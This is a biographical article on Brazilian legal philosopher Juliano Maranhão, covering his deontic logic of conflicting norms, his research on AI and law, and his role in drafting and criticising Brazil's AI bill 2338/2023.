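# Juliano Maranhão: legal philosopher, logician and adviser on AI regulation in Brazil

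## Legal training, the logic of norms and the post at USP (to 2015)

Juliano Souza de Albuquerque Maranhão is a Brazilian legal philosopher who teaches at the law school of the University of São Paulo (USP). Brazil's Senate and its National Council of Justice, which oversees court administration, have sought his advice on rules for artificial intelligence. He came to that subject much earlier through deontic logic, the formal study of reasoning about obligation, permission and prohibition. He later helped found Lawgorithm, an association for research on AI and law.

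### From the 1990s to a post at USP

In December 2022, at the meeting where the Senate's commission of jurists on AI approved its report, Maranhão placed his first talks on AI in the 1990s. The minutes, the Senado Federal's *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), record his tribute to an absent colleague, the data-protection scholar Danilo Doneda. Maranhão recalled that the two used to meet at conferences, where Doneda spoke about personal data and he spoke about AI, and that their talks always came last, when people were already leaving. His recollection is decent evidence of how little interest the subject drew, but weaker evidence of what he was working on, since he gave no specific dates or titles.

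The record is firmer from 2001, when Maranhão's eight-page paper *Refinement. A tool to deal with inconsistencies* (2001) appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law and won him the Donald Berman Award. The prize goes to the best student paper at each conference, according to *Donald Berman Best Student Paper Award winners*, a list from the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law (IAAIL), the field's scholarly society. It rewarded that one paper, three years before he had a doctorate, though biographical notes tend to call him a "Donald Berman Award winner", which sounds like an honour for a career. The prize does have some standing. IAAIL called it long-standing in *Winners of AI & Law Conference Best Paper Awards Announced* (2015), when the society added three other paper awards, and the Max Planck Institute for Private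 Law's *Wijnand van Woerkom receives Donald H. Berman Award for Best Student Paper* (2026) credits the latest winning article with quality and originality.

Maranhão took his doctorate in law at USP in 2004 and became a postdoctoral researcher in the computer science department of Utrecht University in 2005. His entry in the Brazilian research database BrCris, *Juliano Souza de Albuquerque Maranhão*, also lists undated visiting research at the universities of Miami, Leipzig and Maastricht. The move to a computer science department fits the subject of his prize paper, inconsistency, because anyone who writes a program to apply legal rules has to decide what it should do when two rules give opposite answers.

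At USP he belongs to the Department of Philosophy and General Theory of Law. The department studies questions common to the branches of law, namely what a norm is, when it is valid, how norms form a system and how lawyers may interpret them.

Academics at USP normally start as *Professor Doutor*, a post filled by public competition; the Faculdade de Direito da USP (2026) advertised two such posts in civil law in March 2026. *Livre-docência* is a title above the doctorate and requires a further public competition of qualifications and examinations. *Edital FD 11/2024* (Faculdade de Direito da USP, 2024) announced one for Maranhão's department. The title goes with the rank of associate professor, which is second only to full professor (*titular*).

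When Maranhão obtained the title is less clear than his biographies suggest. BrCris lists him as *livre-docente* since 2007. *Juliano Souza Albuquerque Maranhão*, a profile on the site of FAPESP, São Paulo's state research foundation, also gives 2007 for the associate professorship, but in the same words, so the two count as one source. However, the Instituto Brasileiro de Filosofia's *Revista Brasileira de Filosofia* introduces him as "Professor Doutor da USP" in its issue for July to December 2009. He was the issue's responsible editor and would presumably have caught a mistake about his own rank. The phrase also does not look like the journal's standard courtesy title, since the byline of another USP professor in the issue gives the degree and the post separately.

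The most likely explanation is that USP appointed him *Professor Doutor* in 2007, that he passed the *livre-docência* examination some time after the 2009 issue, and that later notes treated the two events as one. Only the faculty's record of the examination could prove this.

### Conflicting norms and refinement

Lawyers are used to conflicting rules, but in logic such conflicts can make a normative system useless. A normative system, in the technical sense, is a set of norms together with everything that follows from them. Suppose one norm obliges a person to do p and another obliges the same person not to do p. Under the standard rules of deontic logic, the two combine into an obligation to do both p and not-p. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so the person is also obliged to do q, whatever q is. A clash between two minor regulations would then make everything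 obligatory, and the system could no longer guide anybody.

One remedy is to switch to a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement. The doctoral thesis *Controle das decisões jurídicas pela técnica do auto-precedente* (2008), which had Maranhão among its examiners, applied such a logic to legal expert systems. Refinement keeps the logic but removes the conflict by narrowing the conditions under which one of the norms applies, for instance by adding an exception.

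In an invented example, one rule bans vehicles from a park and another obliges ambulances to take the shortest route, which runs through the park. Let v stand for "it is a vehicle", a for "it is an ambulance", p for "it drives through the park" and O for "it is obligatory that".

| | Before refinement | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Park rule | O(v → ¬p): vehicles must keep out | O((v ∧ ¬a) → ¬p): vehicles other than ambulances must keep out |
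| Ambulance rule | O(a → p): ambulances must drive through | O(a → p): unchanged |
| What an ambulance driver must do | Drive through and keep out | Drive through |
| What any other driver must do | Keep out | Keep out |

The exception has to be written into the ban itself. If the city merely added a third rule, "ambulances may enter", the conflict would remain, because the ban on all vehicles would still cover ambulances. Logic also doesn't determine which rule should change, since obliging ambulances to take the shortest route *outside* the park would restore consistency just as well. To choose between the two changes, a lawyer needs a reason from outside logic, such as the purpose of the rules or the principle that the more specific rule prevails.

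Conflicts between conditional norms are also hard to recognise. Georg Henrik von Wright, the Finnish philosopher who founded modern deontic logic, tested a set of norms for consistency by asking whether all its obligations could be fulfilled together, along with any one of its permissions. The unrefined park rules pass that test, since in a city without ambulances nobody would break either of them. Maranhão considered this result wrong. In "Condicionalidade e a lógica de implicação normativa de Von Wright", one of his two articles in the 2009 issue of the Instituto Brasileiro de Filosofia's journal, he first turns each norm into a practical instruction. O(a → b), "it is obligatory that if a, then b", becomes "if a is the case, one must do b". The condition now lies outside the duty, so nobody can comply by preventing the condition from arising. His example is a duty to provide a kindergarten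 place for every child born, which an authority should not be able to satisfy by ensuring that there are no births. A set of norms is then inconsistent if it imposes incompatible duties in the same case, as the unrefined park rules do.

He defines what follows from a set of norms in the same way. A norm follows if doing the opposite of what it requires would mean disobeying a norm already in the set. His first version was far too strong, because an obligation that held under one condition then held under every condition, which made the conditions pointless. He fixed this by limiting the test to the condition that the derived norm mentions, an idea he adapted from the Argentine legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin.

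Maranhão admitted that the repaired system still had a flaw. For example, one rule might forbid keeping dogs while another requires anyone who keeps one to put up a warning sign. If someone has a dog, the system yields both a duty to have no dog and a duty to put up the sign. Maranhão also left open whether such a logic can apply every general rule to all its special cases while insisting that duties never conflict. Von Wright had given up the second principle, and the Swedish logician Bengt Hansson the first. The choice matters a good deal for law because statutes contain many general rules whose exceptions appear in other articles.

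### The 2009 article on logic and the ontology of norms

Maranhão's other article in the issue, "Lógica e ontologia das normas", asks whether contradictions between legal norms exist at all. Legal interpreters traditionally postulate that a legal order is consistent, as though a single rational legislator had written it. He found the postulate puzzling. It requires interpreters to remove conflicts, which presupposes that conflicts exist. But if interpretation determines what the law is, and the interpretation must be consistent, then the law never contained the conflicts.

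The question leads him to an older problem, which the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen posed in the 1930s. Someone who must close the window and the door must, it seems, close the door. But logicians define "follows from" and "contradicts" in terms of truth, and a command such as "close the door" is neither true nor false, so strictly speaking norms should have no logic. One way around this is to reason about descriptions of norms ("the code contains a norm that requires p"), which can be true or false. But this loses the familiar logical relations, since one can report without contradiction that a code contains two opposite norms.

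Von Wright tried two solutions, which Maranhão reads as two different views of what a norm is. In *Norm and Action* (1963), Von Wright held that a norm exists only if it is consistent with the rest of the legislator's will. He came to find this unrealistic, because real legal orders do contain conflicting norms. By 1983 he held that a norm exists once an authority has issued it, even if it contradicts other norms. On this view, a contradiction means only that nobody can comply with both norms and that the legislator, who aims to be obeyed, has acted irrationally. The theorems of deontic logic then become standards for judging legislation.

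Maranhão also draws on the later Wittgenstein's idea that what people experience as logical necessity is a rule so deeply rooted in a shared practice that they cannot imagine doing otherwise. Wittgenstein imagined a lawgiver who deliberately issues contradictory orders to bewilder people or to make sure of punishing them, and such orders would serve that purpose very well. The ban on contradiction therefore belongs to one particular activity, guiding people's conduct, which Maranhão thinks may be the only activity legal scholars engage in. A jurist can report that two general rules conflict, but cannot advise a client that an act is both required and forbidden without looking incompetent.

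His evidence comes from a case in Brazil's Supreme Court on whether a woman may end a pregnancy when the fetus has anencephaly, a fatal failure of the brain to develop. Article 124 of the Penal Code punishes abortion. Article 128 exempts abortions performed by a doctor when nothing else can save the woman's life, or when the pregnancy results from rape and she consents. Some justices reasoned that anencephaly is not among the listed exceptions, so the general prohibition applies. Another appealed to human dignity in the Constitution, which outranks the Code. The justices disagreed openly about the conflict between the Code and the Constitution, but Maranhão observes that none of them mentioned that articles 124 and 128 contradict each other as they stand, since article 124 forbids abortion in all cases and article 128 allows it in two.

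Reconciling the two articles requires the unstated premises that clashing texts should be read as covering different cases and that a specific rule displaces a general one. The example of the park and the ambulance has the same structure. Lawyers make the refinement so automatically that they see no contradiction.

This is persuasive as an observation about lawyers, although it rests on his own reconstruction of the opinions in a single case. A strict reader could also object that article 128 only exempts such abortions from punishment, which is not quite the same as permitting them. The philosopher Graham Priest poses a harder challenge. He believes that some contradictions are true, including some in law, and argues that anyone who denies this must show that apparent conflicts can *always* be resolved. Maranhão replies that this burden is trivial, because resolving conflicts is a condition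 of interpreting law. He adds that asking what happens if a conflict cannot be resolved assumes that norms exist independently of their interpretation. They may, and many legal positivists would say that they do. Maranhão deliberately avoids that dispute, so his reply to Priest is convincing only to the extent that readers are willing to avoid it too.

He entered the dispute three years later with *Positivismo jurídico lógico-inclusivo* (2012). Legal positivism holds that what counts as law depends on social facts such as enactment, whatever the law's moral merit. In his last writings, the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen concluded that a norm which follows from enacted norms is still not law until some authority enacts it too. Maranhão's book defends the opposite view from within positivism. According to its section headings, norms derived by deduction are legal reasons, and so are principles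 derived by abduction, or inference to the best explanation. The Madrid publisher Marcial Pons published a Spanish translation, *Positivismo jurídico lógico-incluyente* (2017), with a preliminary study by the legal philosopher José Juan Moreso.

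## Frankfurt, Lawgorithm and research on AI in law (from 2016)

From 2016 to 2019 Maranhão held a research fellowship from Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation and a visiting professorship at Goethe University Frankfurt. BrCris lists these dates but no host or project, so his papers are the best guide to what he worked on there. His logic papers continue his earlier study of norms and add a way to represent the values behind them.

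### Values in the logic of interpretation

Under refinement, lawyers had to choose, for reasons outside logic, which of two conflicting norms to narrow. In *Value assessment and revision in legal interpretation* (2019), Maranhão and Giovanni Sartor of the University of Bologna tried to include that choice in the formal model. They define interpretation as revising a theory about what the norms are. The theory contains conceptual rules about what counts as what, deontological rules about duties, and axiological rules about values.

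In an adapted version of the park example, a conceptual rule classes a mobility scooter as a vehicle, a deontological rule bans vehicles from the park, and under axiological rules, excluding the scooter brings a small gain in safety and a large loss of access for disabled visitors. An interpreter who finds the loss greater than the gain has a reason to revise the theory, either by no longer counting the scooter as a vehicle or by adding an exception to the ban.

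Maranhão and Sartor write these rules in input/output logic, in which a norm takes a situation as input and gives a duty as output. The norm doesn't have to be true or false, so the logic avoids Jørgensen's problem. Maranhão had presented this architecture in 2017, and the method for balancing values came from Sartor. In 2018 Maranhão published a paper with Edelcio de Souza on contraction, which means removing an unwanted consequence from a set of norms.

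*Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* (2020) cites Maranhão's work with Sartor among the models that combine several modes of legal reasoning. It also repeats some questions that Sartor and Trevor Bench-Capon raised in 2003, such as whether values can be ordered and how to compare sets of them. These questions affect any model of this kind, because someone has to supply the weights and the logic can derive their consequences without establishing whether the weights are right.

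### Lawgorithm and the research centres

Lawgorithm's full name is Associação Lawgorithm de Pesquisa em Inteligência Artificial. In Brazilian law, an association is a group of people organised for a non-economic purpose. The Latin American Lawyer's *Maranhão & Menezes starts its activities with a focus on AI* describes Maranhão as one of Lawgorithm's founders. According to ZoomInfo's commercial directory entry *Lawgorithm*, USP professors started the group to study how AI can help lawyers and its social and ethical effects in legal systems. A commercial directory is weak evidence, but the description fits the association's name and legal form. Neither source gives the founding year or names the other founders.

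The association was active by the first half of 2021. *Inteligência artificial aplicada ao direito e o direito da inteligência artificial* (Maranhão, Florêncio and Almada, 2021) listed Maranhão as director of Lawgorithm and his co-authors, Juliana Abrusio Florêncio and Marco Almada, as researchers there. Other biographies call him president, but this may well be the same office. BrCris uses "President" in English and "Diretor-Presidente", a common Brazilian title for the head of an organisation, in Portuguese. Bernardo Fico held the separate post of executive director by February 2025.

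Lawgorithm's best-documented project is the 2021 International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law, part of the series in which Maranhão had won his student prize twenty years earlier. USP hosted it online from 21 to 25 June, with Maranhão as conference chair and Adam Wyner of Swansea University as programme chair (IAAIL, *ICAIL 2021*, 2021). The conference website used Lawgorithm's domain, and the blogger gauntlet173 directed viewers to the association's YouTube channel for the talks (*ICAIL 2021*, 2021). Almost 1,400 people registered, according to Interactive AI Magazine's *ICAIL 2021*. The pandemic had forced the conference fully online for the first time, which probably helped attendance.

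Lawgorithm is also involved in the CoDiTech Moot, a competition that introduces students and young professionals to arbitration and technology law. Maranhão coordinates it. Fico spoke for Lawgorithm at the opening of the second edition, according to Faculdade de Direito da USP's *A importância da arbitragem na área da tecnologia ganha destaque na abertura*.

BrCris lists Maranhão as an associate researcher at two centres outside the association, USP's Center for Artificial Intelligence and IARA, which does applied research on AI in smart cities. The listing doesn't give his start dates or describe his work at either centre.

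### Coded rules and learned patterns

When he explains legal AI to practitioners, Maranhão contrasts two generations of systems. An expert system has a structure that people define in advance, with a knowledge base of coded rules and an inference engine that applies them to the facts of a case. A data-driven system starts from a mathematical model and sets its parameters by training on past examples. The expert system can show its reasoning, but the data-driven system can handle far more material.

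In slides on the website of Brazil's property-registry institute, Maranhão illustrates the expert system with articles 124 and 128 of the Penal Code, the abortion provisions he used in his 2009 article. He merges them into one instruction: if doctor and risk to life or rape and consent, then abortion is permitted, else it is not. The person writing the code has already made the refinement that removes the contradiction between the two articles, and has also decided that "not punished" means "permitted".

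The example also shows, probably by accident, how exact such coding must be. The instruction has no brackets, which hardly matters on a slide but would matter in a court's software. Most programming languages group "and" before "or", so a computer would permit an abortion after rape, with the woman's consent, even if no doctor performed it, which article 128 does not allow.

Other knowledge-based systems work with competing arguments. As Maranhão and colleagues explain, such a system accepts a conclusion if it can build an argument for it that withstands every counter-argument. Many of the arguments rest on factors, which are typical features of a case that favour one side. For example, rape is a factor in favour of permitting an abortion, and the absence of a doctor is a factor against it. VJAP, a program from 2017, uses arguments about values to predict the outcome of trade-secret cases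 and writes a justification for its prediction.

A judge can retrace the reasoning of all these systems, but experts have to build the knowledge base and someone has to extract the relevant facts of each case by hand. Maranhão and colleagues say this is why practitioners use such systems less than their theoretical sophistication might suggest.

Some legal standards are also difficult to code. The registry slides quote a 2019 rule of the National Council of Justice that requires notaries and registrars to look for signs of money laundering. One sign is a gift of real estate worth at least R$100,000 to somebody with no apparent family tie to the donor. A programmer could fairly easily write that as a condition. But notaries must also watch for "unusual" operations, which no list of conditions can fully define. Maranhão put the word "unusual" in capitals, after several slides on pattern recognition,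 so he presumably saw a use for machine learning in detecting such operations.

Data-driven systems are most obviously useful to courts for handling large volumes of text. In slides for a training school of Brazil's federal prosecution service, Maranhão lists court tasks for automation, from registering cases, classifying information and grouping similar cases, through producing statistics that help steer cases towards settlement, to drawing conclusions about evidence and issuing interim orders and final judgments. A final judgment needs reasons that the losing party can challenge, whereas a wrongly grouped case can easily be moved.

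His main example of an overrated system is a program by Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues that the press presented in 2016 as an artificial judge. It learned from the texts of European Court of Human Rights decisions (250 on torture, 80 on fair trial and 254 on privacy) to predict whether the court had found a violation, and it was right in 79% of cases. Maranhão objects that guessing would be right 50% of the time, that the program can't explain its answers, and that it needs most of the decision's text to work. The last objection is the most damaging because the court writes its account of a case knowing the outcome, so the wording may reveal the outcome. A lawyer who wants a prediction has no such text.

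Maranhão and colleagues also cite an American system that predicted with about 75% accuracy when appeal judges would disagree. The strongest predictors were where the judges sat, how long their opinions were and how many precedents they cited, although the system's designers had expected ideology to matter most. Such correlations may be real, but no judge could justify a decision by where the judges sat.

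Maranhão calls the missing element normative justification, which shows why the law supports a system's output. He distinguishes it from empirical explanation, which identifies what led the system to that output. He argues that automated courts need explainable systems because judges must be able to trust them, the public expects transparency, and due process entitles the parties to contest what is held against them.

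### The 2021 article and credit scoring

The article with Florêncio and Almada places this contrast within a wider division between "AI applied to law", the tools that lawyers and courts use, and the "law of AI", the rules for AI systems wherever people use them. The two overlap in court, since a judge's software has to satisfy both the general rules on AI and the duty to give reasons, which Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure makes an essential part of every judgment.

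On the law of AI, Maranhão and colleagues doubted that general ethical principles would achieve much. They cited a 2019 count of at least 84 sets of AI guidelines. Principles meant for everyone tend to be too abstract to apply, and organisations can adopt vague ones instead of rules that would protect people, a practice known as ethics-washing. Fear of misuse can also keep a society from using systems that would benefit it. Maranhão and his colleagues preferred to start from concrete cases and develop separate principles for medicine, commerce, law and other sectors. Such principles would be easier to apply, but they suit specialised systems better than general-purpose ones, which may serve both a hospital and a court.

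Maranhão and colleagues proposed hybrid systems for AI applied to law. Machine learning would extract the factors and arguments from case documents, and a logical model of argument would use them to predict the result and construct a justification. This would avoid most of the manual work that holds back knowledge-based systems and provide the justifications that data-driven systems lack. They also expected better predictions, because judgments depend on the arguments as well as the facts. That is plausible, but the article reviews the literature and doesn't test a hybrid against a purely statistical system.

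A hybrid would still be partly opaque, since a learned model would pick out the factors, but its mistakes would be easier to catch. A judge can much more easily check whether a case file mentions a rape than whether a correlation across thousands of judgments is sound.

The article also discusses computable law, meaning legal norms in a form that machines can process. People cannot supervise every decision that AI systems make, even if each comes with a good explanation, so Maranhão and colleagues want the systems to adjust their own actions to the law. Designers can build in some compliance beforehand, but they can't foresee every situation, and the values they build in may conflict. A system with a formal representation of the norms could apply them to the situation it is in. It would need a way to deal with conflicting norms, the subject of Maranhão's 2001 student paper. USP's law school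 has offered graduate courses on computable law since 2019.

Maranhão's work on AI law includes credit scoring, which estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. Maranhão and Campos (2023) discuss it in *Inteligência artificial, credit scoring e proteção de dados*, a chapter for a treatise on data protection. Ricardo Campos also has a Frankfurt connection. According to CPDP, a data-protection conference, he has a master's degree and doctorate from Goethe University and a post in its law faculty.

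Article 20 of Brazil's general data-protection law requires those who make fully automated decisions with personal data to provide information about the criteria and procedures used. In the 2021 article, Maranhão and colleagues observed that this wording fits knowledge-based systems best, which helps to explain why credit scoring is a difficult case. A lender that refuses everyone below a certain income can state that rule. If a lender instead uses a learned model that combines hundreds of variables, it can list them and describe the training, but an applicant may still not learn why they were rejected.

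### Language models and the contrast

The 2021 article appeared before ChatGPT, which Maranhão discussed with the law faculty's news service in February 2023. Language models do not fit easily into either of his two generations, because they learn patterns from data but can also write premises, arguments and conclusions in ordinary language.

In one example from his slides for the prosecution school, Maria goes to the park, sees a dog near a tree, plays with a cat and goes home. The slide has answers for where Maria went and what she saw, but only question marks for whether she saw the cat and whether she was afraid of it, which the text doesn't state. Language models now draw such inferences easily.

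They can also take over much of the extraction that made knowledge-based systems so laborious. Pereira, Assumpcao and colleagues (2024) tested a system built on language models, *INACIA*, for Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, which audits public spending. The system extracts information from case documents, assesses the legal plausibility of a case and drafts proposals for the decision. In November 2023, Brazil's Supreme Court had issued a public call for generative AI models to support its work (Almada and Zanatta, 2024).

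The division between systems that explain themselves and systems that scale is therefore much less clear than it was in 2021. The distinction between explanation and justification has held up better. A language model may produce a convincing legal argument that has little to do with how it reached its answer. The same can happen with judges, whose written reasons sometimes come after the decision, and legal systems accept this because others can examine those reasons on appeal. A court could treat a model's draft in the same way, checking that the facts are in the file, the cited rules exist and the conclusion follows from them. The argument models in Maranhão's hybrid proposal could help with the last check.

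## Advice to the Senate on the AI bill (from 2022)

In 2022 Maranhão, who had been writing about the law of AI, began helping to draft it. On 17 February Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of Brazil's Senate, appointed a commission of jurists to draft a substitute for three AI bills already before Congress. The Chamber of Deputies had passed one of them, Bill 21/2020, which consisted mostly of general principles. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was its rapporteur, responsible for the report and the text.

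### The commission's draft

Maranhão was one of the commission's 18 members, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). The commission held four days of public hearings in April and May 2022, received 102 written submissions and organised an international seminar in June. Five subgroups then prepared chapters of the draft. Maranhão did not coordinate any of them, but Mendes gave special thanks to him and six other members for their work on the discussions and the text. It is hard to tell which passages he influenced because, as Cueva remarked, the members voiced their opinions intensely in internal meetings and very little in public ones.

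The commission approved its report on 1 December 2022 and delivered it on 6 December. The report ran to more than 900 pages, and the draft law had just over 40 articles. Pacheco introduced the draft law in 2023 as Bill 2338/2023.

The draft defined AI broadly enough to include both machine learning and systems based on logic and coded knowledge, the two generations that Maranhão contrasts in his work. It placed duties on suppliers, who develop a system, and on operators, who use one professionally. When Mendes presented it on 1 December, she described three pillars of rights, risk levels and governance duties, according to Senado Federal's minutes.

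The rights belonged to anyone affected by an AI system, however low its risk. People could demand to know whether they were dealing with AI, ask for an explanation of its output and contest decisions that significantly affected them. They also had rights to human involvement, privacy and the correction of discriminatory bias.

The risk levels determined how strictly the law would treat a system. The draft banned three uses: subliminal techniques that lead people to harm themselves, systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability to the same effect, and "social scoring", in which public authorities rank people by their behaviour or personality. It also listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit assessment, medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles and the administration of justice. Suppliers would have to check their systems against this list before putting them on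 the market.

Some governance duties, mainly on transparency, applied to every system. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems also had to keep documentation and automatic logs, test reliability, manage data to reduce bias, and take technical steps to make results explainable.

Liability followed the same division. If a high-risk or banned system caused harm, the supplier and the operator would have to pay even without fault, each according to their part in the harm. For other systems, the law would presume fault, and the supplier or operator would have to disprove it. The stricter rules of Brazil's Consumer Protection Code would still apply to dealings with consumers.

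Mendes called the text unanimous and said the members had not imagined they could achieve this. Cueva described it as perhaps an average of their opinions. The unanimity shows that Maranhão accepted the draft, but he might have written it differently himself.

### Investment and foundation models

At the meeting on 1 December, Maranhão said the commission had followed international experience and concentrated on relations between suppliers, operators, users and the people affected. He pointed out that the draft did not cover other concerns, including the environment, jobs, and investment and public-private partnerships to develop AI. He expected public policy, and possibly later regulation, to deal with them.

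OpenAI had released ChatGPT the day before. When Maranhão spoke to the temporary Senate committee examining the bill on 17 October 2023, he returned to the subject of investment because of generative AI. Senado Federal's *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023) contains the full speech. He argued that foundation models, general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks, had changed the structure of the market. Developers used to build specialised systems independently. Now some companies would supply computing power, expertise and data, others would build or adapt foundation models, and the rest would only apply them. A large model cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so Brazil had to decide whether to build such models or merely use them. He thought Brazil could lead in Portuguese-language models and perhaps also serve speakers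 of Spanish and other Latin languages.

The senators had been hearing supporters of the two main bills argue about investment. Those who preferred Bill 21/2020 said the detailed governance rules in Bill 2338 would hold back investment. Their opponents replied that general principles gave investors no legal certainty. Maranhão thought the bills should complement each other, but pointed out that neither had specific rules to remove the institutional obstacles to investment.

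Maranhão said, for example, that public bodies were developing AI systems in-house because procurement rules were too rigid for buying tailor-made ones, so the law could favour more flexible contracts. He added that the national fund for science and technology could pay for computing capacity, databases and specialist training, and that companies could finance research at public universities more easily, as they do in Germany. However, he did not want legislation on everything, and preferred to let the courts develop an answer on the authorship of AI-generated works before Congress made rules.

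Maranhão also told the senators that he was a director of Legal Grounds, an institute whose forum on responsible AI brings together companies and public bodies that use AI heavily. Some of his concerns about foundation models had come up there. He was therefore partly conveying the worries of organisations that the bill would regulate, although this does not affect whether his argument about investment is sound.

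He returned to the subject at a hearing on 2 July 2024. Senado Federal's *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) transcribes the hearing, with gaps where his connection failed. By then the committee had published revised versions of the bill. One listed eleven measures to promote innovation, and Maranhão complained that the latest kept only three. These were essentially regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, and support for small and medium-sized companies. He considered such support important but insufficient for a country that wanted to compete globally. Even the eleven measures had been only guidelines. He wanted binding rules, or at least a deadline for the government to issue them.

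He now included energy in his account of the market, seeing an opportunity for Brazil to supply clean energy to the AI industry, especially if international rules came to require it. He welcomed the environmental provisions in the revised bill. He also thought the country's digital court and health records could serve as training data for large models.

Maranhão exaggerated when he told this hearing that the original bill had no rules on promoting AI. One of the commission's five subgroups had worked on innovation, and the draft provided for sandboxes and a right to mine data. He had cited the article on sandboxes in 2023. His narrower complaint is fair, because neither measure would finance a data centre or a foundation model.

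### The certification proposal

Maranhão made a more fundamental criticism in *Estado, Direito e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial* (2024), his slides for a Senate seminar on democracy and new technologies. They list three "vices" inherited from the modern state, each a mistaken or incomplete view of how conduct stops being optional. The slides are brief, so readers have to infer the reasoning behind some of the examples.

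Maranhão points to binding sources of duties besides outside intervention by the state, such as new forms of contract in international markets, certification schemes, international organisations and the terms of use of digital platforms. One vice is to think that duties come only from state intervention.

Another is to think that law works only by imposing expectations about what people ought to do. He cites two Supreme Court cases on whether judges may block WhatsApp. Judges had ordered blocks when the company did not hand over users' data, and the company replied that encryption prevented it from reading their messages. Maranhão presumably means that the design of a technology can determine what people are able to do, whatever a court orders.

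Finally, he criticizes the assumption that duties exist to protect individual rights. His example is the *New York Times*'s copyright claim against OpenAI, which he mentions next to a sentence saying that independent journalism is vital to democracy. He seems to mean that a copyright claim protects a publisher's right and may do little for the survival of journalism, which concerns the whole public.

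He then describes Bill 2338 as the "traditional model", and his description matches all three criticisms. He says it imposes risk-management rules from outside and across all sectors, in the name of a list of rights, and threatens suppliers and operators with sanctions. In his view, this leaves open how Brazil will enter the AI market and how companies will become committed to managing risk responsibly. He proposes measures to foster innovation and remove obstacles to investment so that Brazil can enter the market. To encourage responsible risk management, he also proposes a voluntary scheme, validated by the state, in which private bodies certify AI systems and award a "responsible AI" seal.

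To compare the two models, suppose a bank uses a machine-learning system to score loan applicants, the kind of system Maranhão had discussed in his 2023 chapter with Ricardo Campos. The certification column adds details that his slides leave open.

| | Commission's 2022 draft | Voluntary certification |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bank uses the model | The supplier must classify it as high risk, test and document it, and act against bias | The bank decides whether to seek the seal; if it does, a private body examines the model |
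| When the bank rejects an applicant | The applicant can demand an explanation and contest the decision | The applicant relies on existing law, such as article 20 of the data protection law, and on anything extra that the seal requires |
| If the bank neglects its duties | A public authority can impose sanctions | The bank can lose the seal |
| If the applicant suffers harm | The Consumer Protection Code applies | The Consumer Protection Code applies |

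Certification has some advantages. A specialist examiner might discover more about the model than a bank does when documenting it itself, and could revise the tests faster than Congress revises a law. A bank that values the seal would also have a reason to cooperate. But the bank with the worst model has the least reason to apply, and people who urgently need a loan can seldom choose their lender by its seal. How well certification works would also depend heavily on who sets the standard and who pays the examiner, which the slides do not specify.

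Maranhão's objection to rules that cut across all sectors is consistent with the preference for sector-specific principles in his 2021 article. But a voluntary seal carries the risk of ethics-washing described in that article, unless the state refuses to validate weak standards.

Maranhão calls his proposal an "alternative or preparatory regulation". As preparation for the bill, it could show which tests work before Congress made them compulsory. But if it permanently replaced the bill, people would go without the bill's new rights whenever a company declined to take part.

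### The case for binding rules

Mendes had defended the bill's combination of rights and risk levels at the October 2023 hearing, before Maranhão spoke. She argued that AI systems make mistakes and learn from data that reflect existing discrimination, so people need a way to discover and correct the errors. She cited a survey by Pablo Nunes in which 90% of those arrested through facial recognition in Brazil were Black. The risk levels keep the burden proportionate, since a spam filter can do far less harm than a system that can send someone to prison. Her argument is strongest where people cannot avoid the system. A suspect does not choose which facial recognition software the police use, so a voluntary seal would offer little protection unless the police had to buy certified software.

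Bruno Bioni, founder of the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil and another former member of the commission, defended the bill's level of detail at the same hearing. He argued that a principle such as non-discrimination achieves nothing unless the law also provides the means to apply it, such as explanations and impact assessments.

At the July 2024 hearing, Paula Guedes, a researcher for the digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, said that private codes of conduct were no longer enough to prevent harm. She also asked the senators to restore credit scoring to the high-risk list, because the latest version of the bill had removed it. Under that version, the bank in the comparison above would not have had the special duties that apply to high-risk systems.

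The speakers disagreed about cost. Guedes cited a European Commission study in which only 5% to 15% of AI systems counted as high risk, with extra costs of 5% to 10% in previously unregulated sectors and almost none in sectors already regulated. Jean Paul Neumann of Assespro, a federation of technology companies, predicted that governance could cost more than the AI project itself. Guedes's figures came from Europe and Neumann gave no calculation, so neither established what the bill would cost a Brazilian company.

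In July 2025, after the Senate had passed the bill, Bioni, Mendes and Almeida published *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA* (2025) in the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo*. They mainly argued against using a deregulatory law from the state of Goiás as a national model, and mentioned neither Maranhão nor certification. But they also disputed the view that the bill imposes rigid rules from above. They described it as less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act, because existing sector agencies would do much of the supervision while the data protection authority coordinated them. An automatic irrigation system would need no impact assessment, but a system that decides who receives social assistance would face stricter duties. They also stressed co-regulation, in which companies and regulators work out rules together, and compared it to how the central bank and financial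 institutions created Pix, Brazil's instant payment system.

This addresses part of Maranhão's criticism, because sector agencies can adapt the rules to banking or medicine and companies have a say in them. However, the duties remain compulsory, which he objected to and his critics considered necessary. The two sides disagree much less about investment. Bioni and colleagues wanted the Chamber to add shared data spaces for training AI, money for licensing protected data and support for open research, much of which Maranhão had also requested from the Senate.

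### Whether his view changed after 2022

Maranhão was already interested in investment in December 2022, but his account of why the draft left it out changed. At first he presented the omission as a choice that "we" had made in line with good international practice. In 2023 he said that the commission had considered such rules but not included them. By July 2024 he was saying that he had "insisted a lot" on a chapter about investment. These accounts are compatible, since he could have lost the argument in private and then supported the compromise in public, but the public minutes don't confirm that this happened.

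He did change his mind about the bill's basic design. In 2022 he had explained its focus on suppliers, operators and affected people without complaint, but in the 2024 slides he treated that focus as part of an outdated model. The rise of foundation models explains why investment became more urgent to him, but not why he came to doubt the value of binding rights, an objection that rests on his general view of law.

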